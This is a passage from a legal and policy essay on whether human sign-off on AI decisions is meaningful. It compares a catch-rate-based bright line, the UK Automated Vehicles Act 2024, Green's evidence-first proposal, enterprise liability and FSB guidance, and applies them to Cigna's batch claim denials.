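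We can also ask whether the decision was the signer's own. *Owning Decisions* separates accountability, which is about blame and sanctions, from attributability, which is about whether an action expresses something about the person who did it. Thousands of batch signatures show almost nothing about what a doctor thought of any patient, but they do show what the doctor was willing to sign, and it would be fair to ask about that.

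### Feeling responsible for a crash

*Don't blame me* tested how much responsibility overseers feel when software narrows their choices. 274 people watched ten videos from a delivery drone, each showing it run into trouble, and then had up to seven seconds to choose a response. Some could choose from six actions, while for others an AI had greyed out all but four, two or one. They could also reject every action, but did so less than 2 per cent of the time. The AI always left the correct action available, except in the last video, where every action led to a crash. Afterwards the participants rated their own responsibility, the AI's and the developer's.

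Participants felt less responsible when the AI left them only one action to choose than when it left them two, four or six, and there was no significant difference among those larger numbers. The number of actions did not change how responsible they considered the developer. According to the paper's abstract, it did not change how responsible they considered the AI either, but the results section reports a difference between people with one action and people with six. Participants made better decisions only when they had a single action, so the design that improved their decisions was also the one in which they felt least responsible.

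These ratings don't show who deserved blame. Nobody could have prevented the last crash, so the people with six actions had no more power over it than the people with one, yet they felt more responsible. Participants also rated the AI and its developer equally responsible. Most philosophers think software cannot be morally responsible for anything, although *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* argues otherwise, and the opinion of most participants could not settle that disagreement.

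The participants were also judging themselves, in a simulation with no real victims. Someone who had lost property in the crash might have judged them differently. These judgments of blame still matter in practice because jurors make them too, as in the experiments on radiologists' liability.

Employers could misuse this result. Having two options instead of one was enough to change how responsible people felt, so a designer might add a second button that does nothing useful. The paper warns against such pseudo-choices. A reviewer given that button might feel responsible for errors without being any better able to prevent them.

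## Whether the law should draw a bright line between assistance and autonomy

The law could draw a bright line by treating a use of AI as autonomous unless the organisation using it can show that a human checks its work. The system's maker or deployer would be responsible for errors in autonomous use. If the test were how many errors reviewers caught, an employer would not benefit from adding a button that makes reviewers feel responsible.

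### What the test would measure

A regulator could test how well reviewers check by planting known errors in their ordinary work, as the EDPS recommends, and counting how many they catch. The sample would also need correct items, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every error. The pass mark would have to be well above the score expected from guessing. Participants in the heart-sound experiment did little better than guessing once the AI had broken down.

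Suppose the pass mark is 70 per cent and an insurer's doctors catch 30 of 100 planted errors. The insurer's use of the software then counts as autonomous. The insurer must compensate anyone harmed by an error, even without proof that somebody was careless, and can try to recover the money from the software's maker. The doctors don't pay for errors they missed unless they acted dishonestly. If they had caught 85, the use would count as assistance and the ordinary law of fault would apply.

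The burden of proof has to fall on the organisation, because it sets the workload and keeps the records. The test also has to cover one task, at reviewers' normal pace.

Under existing rules, the FDA's exemption depends on whether a doctor could review the software's advice, and Article 22 of the GDPR depends on whether a human was really involved. Neither requires anyone to count the errors a reviewer catches.

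### What the line would achieve

A victim would know whom to pursue, whichever field the error happened in.

The line would also remove the main legal reason for employing a token reviewer. Under Article 22, adding a person can relieve a company of substantial duties. If the person had to catch errors before the company got this benefit, the company would either give them enough time to do so or admit that the process is autonomous. That admission need not be shameful. In *Automation Rights*, Lobel (2024) objects that legislators tend to require a human in the loop even in fields such as health care and transport, where there is significant evidence that automation works. The maker of LumineticsCore already sells diagnoses made without a doctor and says it accepts liability for them.

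I expect the main practical benefit would be measurement, since few of the organisations in the earlier cases have published the share of errors their reviewers catch. A company that wanted the legal advantages of human review would have to find out how well its reviewers perform, and some would find that they perform worse than expected.

### How British law treats self-driving cars

Britain has already drawn such a line in law for road vehicles. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle travels "autonomously" if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". The government can authorise a vehicle that does this safely and legally, and must aim for a standard at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", such as the manufacturer,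 with general responsibility for ensuring that it continues to meet the conditions for authorisation.

The person in the driving seat becomes the "user-in-charge" while the authorised feature is on. If the car runs a red light while she reads a book, she has committed no offence, because the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* gives her immunity for the way the vehicle drives. She can still commit offences unrelated to its driving, such as being drunk or leaving the car parked illegally. She also loses the immunity if she tampers with the equipment so that the feature works where it is not authorised.

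The car may need to give control back, which it does through a "transition demand". The rules on this are detailed, and they address most of the ways in which a sudden handover can make a human a moral crumple zone:

- She must be able to perceive the demand, whatever disabilities a lawful user might have.
- She must have long enough to prepare and take over, and the car must keep driving itself safely in the meantime.
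- The car must alert her again when the time runs out, and must deal safely with the situation if she has not taken over.

Her immunity ends when the time runs out, unless the car then causes harm because it failed to deal safely with her absence. She is also protected if she takes over during a danger the car created, provided she drives as well as a careful and competent driver could in the circumstances.

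A 2018 crash in Arizona shows why the handover period matters. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) gives the timeline. An Uber test car had been driving itself for 19 minutes when it detected a pedestrian 5.6 seconds before hitting her. It misclassified her for the next 4.1 seconds because Uber had not programmed it to recognise a jaywalker, and it first warned the human operator 0.2 seconds before impact, which is roughly human reaction time. The operator, who had been looking down, allegedly at a phone, touched the wheel with 0.02 seconds left. Uber settled with the victim's family, according to Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, while prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide.

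0.2 seconds was not a fair handover, but the British immunity would not have helped this operator. The operator's whole job was to watch the road and intervene, so the car was not travelling "autonomously" as the Act defines it. For the same reason, a driver remains liable when using ordinary driver assistance, which steers and brakes but needs the driver to keep watching. A driver who stops watching does not gain immunity, because the government must have authorised the feature as autonomous beforehand.

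Parliament based its line on the technology, not on whether drivers actually pay attention. This is practical because investigators can establish whether an authorised feature was on far more easily than what a driver was thinking about. But it doesn't address the most familiar problem with sign-off, which is that people who are supposed to be watching predictably fail to do so. The bright line for office and medical work would go further than the driving law, because an employer could not classify a use as assistance merely by telling someone to watch.

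The driving law is clearer about who is responsible once a vehicle drives itself. Shoosmiths' *Automated Vehicles Act spotlight on liability* explains that insurers compensate accident victims and the self-driving entity is responsible for how the vehicle drives. Regulators can fine companies that break the rules or withdraw a vehicle's authorisation. Ashfords' *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 revolutionising the future of transportation* adds that false safety information can lead to criminal liability if somebody dies or is seriously injured. The Act also makes it an offence to market driver assistance as self-driving. These rules are largely untried because, according to Carrilho, the government is aiming for full implementation in 2027.

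### Objections to the line

Automation comes in degrees, and a single product may do several tasks. The Swedish screening AI, for example, assisted with reading scans but handled triage alone. The driving law deals with this sensibly by requiring each authorisation to specify the feature, how the user turns it on, and the places and circumstances it covers. 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* calls these "clear boundaries of automation". A car can therefore be autonomous on a motorway but not in a town. The law could likewise treat a hospital's AI as autonomous for triage but as assistance for reading scans.

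Measurements of how many errors reviewers catch are less precise than a bright line. If reviewers catch 70 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate could easily be anywhere from about 60 to 80 per cent. An insurer can narrow that range by planting a thousand errors, but a clinic with two doctors cannot. Regulators could perhaps test a tool with reviewers from many small clinics and apply the result to all of them, but this would mean judging some doctors by their colleagues' performance.

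Firms will also tailor their practices to the threshold. They might plant easy errors, warn staff about test days or lighten the workload beforehand. A regulator could prevent much of this by writing the errors itself and planting them unannounced. It could not plant errors that nobody has thought of, so a hidden bias like the one in Herbert's hiring software might never appear in the test. A company at 71 per cent would also have no legal reason to reach 90. Replacing the bright line with a sliding scale would give it one.

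Another worry is that companies will dismiss weak reviewers who still catch some errors. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to accuse people of benefit fraud. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) reports that 93 per cent of the accusations were wrong when no human was involved, compared with 44 per cent when a human reviewed them.

That is still a dreadful result, but the reviewers may have been better than it suggests. Suppose the two groups of cases were alike, and take 1,000 accusations, of which 930 were false and 70 true. If the reviewers never dropped a true one, they must have dropped about 875 of the false ones to leave 55 false and 70 true:

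55 ÷ (55 + 70) = 44%

875 ÷ 930 = 94%

On these assumptions they had a catch rate of 94 per cent, but nearly half of the people they went on to accuse were innocent. The two groups may well have differed, so I would not put much weight on the 94 per cent figure. But the example shows that the law would have to limit how many errors remain after review, as well as setting a catch rate. Otherwise a company with excellent reviewers could pass the test even if its system was very inaccurate.

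The line would still allow weak reviewers. A company that pays for every error has a reason to keep any reviewer who prevents harm worth more than their salary, but only if victims actually receive compensation. A public agency that bears little of the harm from a false accusation might dismiss the reviewer.

Finally, the line could remove the person a victim would complain to. If April's prospective employer declared its hiring system autonomous, it might not employ Herbert at all. The law can partly solve this by requiring a named contact with access to the records and the power to reverse a decision. That contact would be more use to April than Herbert was. The driving law requires a public register that identifies the company responsible for each authorised vehicle. But no complaints office can give April somebody who considered her application before rejecting it. If she is entitled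 to that, a rule about who pays is not enough, and the law has to require a human decision.

### Green's demand for evidence first

A bright line mostly takes effect after something has gone wrong. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, would rather stop governments from adopting a system until they have shown that people can oversee it. He reviewed 41 policy documents and found that they assume human oversight works, whereas he would start by assuming that it probably doesn't.

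An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all. Some uses would be off limits, and Green puts police facial recognition among them. For the rest, he considers how far the decision needs human discretion and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only humans decide; the algorithm helps where research shows a benefit | Only humans decide |
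| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm decides | Mainly or only humans decide; the algorithm helps where research shows a benefit |

If the plan is for a human and an algorithm to work together, the agency would test the combination, first with ordinary people in a laboratory and then with the staff who would do the job. It would publish the results for approval, either by an elected body or after public comment, and keep monitoring the system once it was in use.

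Green's proposal has the clear advantage of hurting fewer people than the bright line would while everyone finds out whether the reviewers are any good. It also shifts the argument about blame towards the people who chose the system. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, blamed "sloppy" investigative work. Green thinks operators should still be open to blame, depending on whether anyone could reasonably have expected them to do the job.

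Green's proposal would cause delay, and its reach is limited because it was written for public agencies, which have councils and comment procedures to approve their plans. Private insurers have neither. Laboratory tests may also overstate how well reviewers perform, since reviewers will be fresher in a one-hour study than at the end of a shift. The monitoring Green proposes after adoption would help with this problem, and planting errors for reviewers to catch would be a good way to do it.

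Green is sceptical of existing rules on "solely" automated decisions because they encourage agencies to add superficial human involvement. The bright line avoids this criticism only if the catch rate remains part of the test. If lobbyists reduced the test to "a qualified person reviewed the output", the same criticism would apply.

### Deciding what the human is for

Crootof, Kaminski and Price would start with a question that legislators usually skip, namely what they want the human to do. They describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Legislators see something that machines do badly, add a human who does it well, and assume that the pair will have the strengths of both. But the pair has weaknesses of its own, such as automation bias and botched handovers. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles:

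| Role | What the human is there to do |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix outputs that are wrong, biased or unsuited to the case |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision |
| Dignitary | Treat the person affected as a person |
| Accountability | Take the liability or the censure |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risk |
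| Friction | Slow the system down |
| Warm body | Keep a job |
| Interface | Help people to use the system |

A catch rate measures only how well a person catches errors. A doctor who explains an AI's diagnosis to a frightened patient may catch no errors and still be worth having. I think the bright line can allow for this. A hospital could keep the doctor to explain diagnoses, but could not then claim that the doctor was checking them. Naming the person's role would also expose some companies that employ somebody to take the blame, since few would be willing to put that in writing.

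Their approach is weaker as a rule of liability. They want legislators to regulate the whole system of human and machine, as regulators do with railways and nuclear reactors, and they say that no single regulation will fit every case. That is probably true, but their approach leaves a patient whose scan was misread with nobody to claim compensation from.

### Three designs for a human in the loop

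Chiodo and colleagues classify human involvement by its place in the computation. They borrow the idea of an oracle machine, a program that can pause, ask an outside source a question and continue with the answer. Here the human is the outside source. A question is "real" if the human's answer can change the program's output, rather than only stop the program.

In trivial monitoring, the human answers no real questions and can only let through or stop an output that is already settled. In endpoint action, the human answers exactly one question, at the end, and that answer is the output. In involved interaction, the human answers more than one question, with no limit fixed in advance. Computer scientists would call the second a many-one reduction and the third a Turing reduction. With a route planner, the three would mean accepting or ignoring the one route it offers, choosing from a list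 of routes, or entering that you want to visit your sister and then answering questions about when, why and with whom.

The scheme helps identify oversight that exists only formally. Chiodo and colleagues apply it to the SCHUFA case, which they call trivial monitoring because a bank employee seemed to make the final choice but considered only the credit score. They think the law should require at least endpoint action. They prefer involved interaction because it gives people more chances to notice a problem and change the result.

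I doubt that this would work as a legal test. Claude Code in Manual mode seems to be a case of involved interaction, because the agent keeps asking permission and a refusal can send it down a different path. Yet testers caught only 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands planted in it. They had plenty of influence over the agent, but most of them did not use it. Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem when they warn that many small interactions can hide superficial engagement. They also point out that 20 yes-or-no questions are computationally equivalent to one choice among 2²⁰ (over a million) options, far too many for a person to consider.

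Their more troubling point is that the more a human and a machine influence each other, the harder it is to tell which of them caused an error. This is also a serious problem for the bright line, because a catch rate assumes that the machine produces something and a human then checks it. If a lawyer and a chatbot write a brief together over fifty exchanges, there is no separate machine output in which to plant an error.

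Chiodo and colleagues suggest that courts might borrow from British asbestos cases. Workers who developed a deadly cancer after several employers had exposed them to asbestos could not prove whose fibres had caused it. In 2006 the House of Lords made each employer pay in proportion to the exposure it had caused, so an employer responsible for 30 per cent of the exposure paid 30 per cent of the damages. Applying this to AI would be harder, because a chatbot's share of a brief is more difficult to measure than years of exposure.

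### Making the business pay in every case

Under enterprise liability, a business pays for the harm its activities cause whether or not anyone was at fault. This is the most serious alternative to the bright line, because patients could be compensated without it. Suppose two hospitals misread the same kind of scan. Under the bright line, the first hospital pays because its radiologists failed the test, but the second hospital's patient may get nothing because its radiologists passed and the one who reviewed the scan was careful. Under enterprise liability, both hospitals would pay. They would also still have a reason to find good reviewers, since they wouldn't have to pay for the errors those reviewers caught.

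Htin argues for keeping negligence instead, partly because strict liability could discourage innovation and open-source development. American courts often explain negligence with the Hand formula, under which a party is careless if a precaution costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent:

B < P × L

The negligence test B < PL compares the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Suppose a review costs $10, 3 per cent of cases contain an error, and each error costs the victim $400. If the reviewer catches every error, the review prevents an expected loss of 0.03 × $400 = $12, so skipping it looks careless. But with a catch rate of 13.6 per cent, it prevents only $1.63 of expected harm, which is less than the review costs. Courts therefore need to know the catch rate to decide whether a company should have had a human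 check its AI.

Htin would presume that a developer was negligent if its AI caused harm that nobody could explain, unless the developer had followed a recognised standard for managing risk. Deployers would be negligent if they put a human in the loop without designing the job around what people can do. The developer is often the cheapest cost avoider, the party that can prevent the harm for the least money, because it can build in a useful warning once, while thousands of customers would each have to pay for extra checking. The proposal is reasonable, but firms can comply with a standard on paper alone, so it has the same problem with thresholds as the bright line.

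Enterprise liability does not settle whether a medical board may discipline a doctor who signed, or whether a company may tell customers that a doctor made the decision. A bright line could still help answer those questions even if the business always paid.

### Financial regulators look to the firm

Banks have run into the same problem. Industry participants complained about it to the Bank of England in February 2026, according to *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026). By May, executives at the Bank and at the Financial Stability Board were suggesting that overall accountability matters more than the individual reviewer, according to *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026).

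The Financial Stability Board (2026), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, then proposed 12 "sound practices" for firms that use AI. The one on human oversight distinguishes nominal oversight from meaningful oversight, in which people have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. It also lists six forms of oversight, including approving every decision, setting limits in advance and letting customers appeal. For AI agents, the board leans towards "human-in-command", in which people decide how much the agent may do but do not approve each step. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* explains that reviewing every decision does not scale.

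Under the proposal, machines may do most of the monitoring, but "financial institutions and individuals retain ultimate accountability". The FSB also suggests investigating reviewers who consistently approve what an agent recommends. That is worth doing, although testing reviewers with planted errors would reveal more than tracking their approval rates.

Holding the firm accountable suits banking because supervisors can demand a bank's records and punish it without waiting for a customer to sue. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, for instance, plans no rules specific to AI but expects firms to be able to show how their governance works in practice, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. This approach would suit a small software company or a recruiter less well, since nobody supervises them this way. Firms can also choose which of the FSB's practices to adopt. The consultation has closed,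 according to Skadden's *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026). The phrase "institutions and individuals" doesn't specify which individual, so a bank could still pick the most junior one.

The FSB gives health insurance claims as one example of a decision that might suit human approval every time, because accuracy matters more than speed.

### Cigna under three rules

Cigna's batch denials show how much the choice of rule matters. Assume again that doctors signed 300,000 denials in two months, 5 per cent of them wrong, and that only 5 per cent of wrongly denied patients appealed. Applying Green's rule here would require a state insurance regulator in place of an elected council.

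| | Bright line | Green's evidence first | Enterprise liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Cigna can start at once | Cigna must show that doctors catch wrong denials | Cigna can start at once |
| Batch signing | Counts as autonomous | Probably never approved | Makes no difference to who pays |
| The doctors who signed | Not liable for errors they missed | Never have to sign in batches | Cigna pays, but a medical board could still act |
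| Patients who do not appeal | Probably get nothing | Mostly avoid the wrong denial | Probably get nothing |

Enterprise liability does little here. Cigna already owes the money when it wrongly refuses a covered claim, so making it liable without fault adds nothing for a patient who never complains. Cigna's officials estimated a saving of $135 a claim for the nerve test. At that rate, the 15,000 wrong denials would be worth about $2.03 million. Cigna would pay back about $101,000 to the 750 patients who appealed and keep the other $1.92 million. To change Cigna's behaviour, the law would need to penalise each wrong denial, or require the company to look for its errors and repay patients without waiting for appeals.

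The bright line is just as weak on payment, but it would greatly limit what Cigna could claim. Batch signing would fail any test with planted errors, so Cigna could not argue that a doctor had made the decision. In California, giving up that claim would come close to admitting a breach of the rule that Judge Drozd applied. In a state without such a rule, Cigna could keep signing in batches and just change the wording of its letters.

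Green's rule is the only one of the three that would probably have stopped the practice in advance. Whether a patient needs a test can depend on medical history that the list leaves out, so the decision requires discretion, and an experiment with a few dozen doctors would have shown that doctors signing in batches don't exercise any. Cigna could still have used the list to approve claims automatically, since patients would be unlikely to object. For the remaining claims, it would have had to either pay doctors to read the files or pay the claims. Given the cost of proper reviews, it would probably have paid many of them, perhaps including the one for Nick van Terheyden's blood test.
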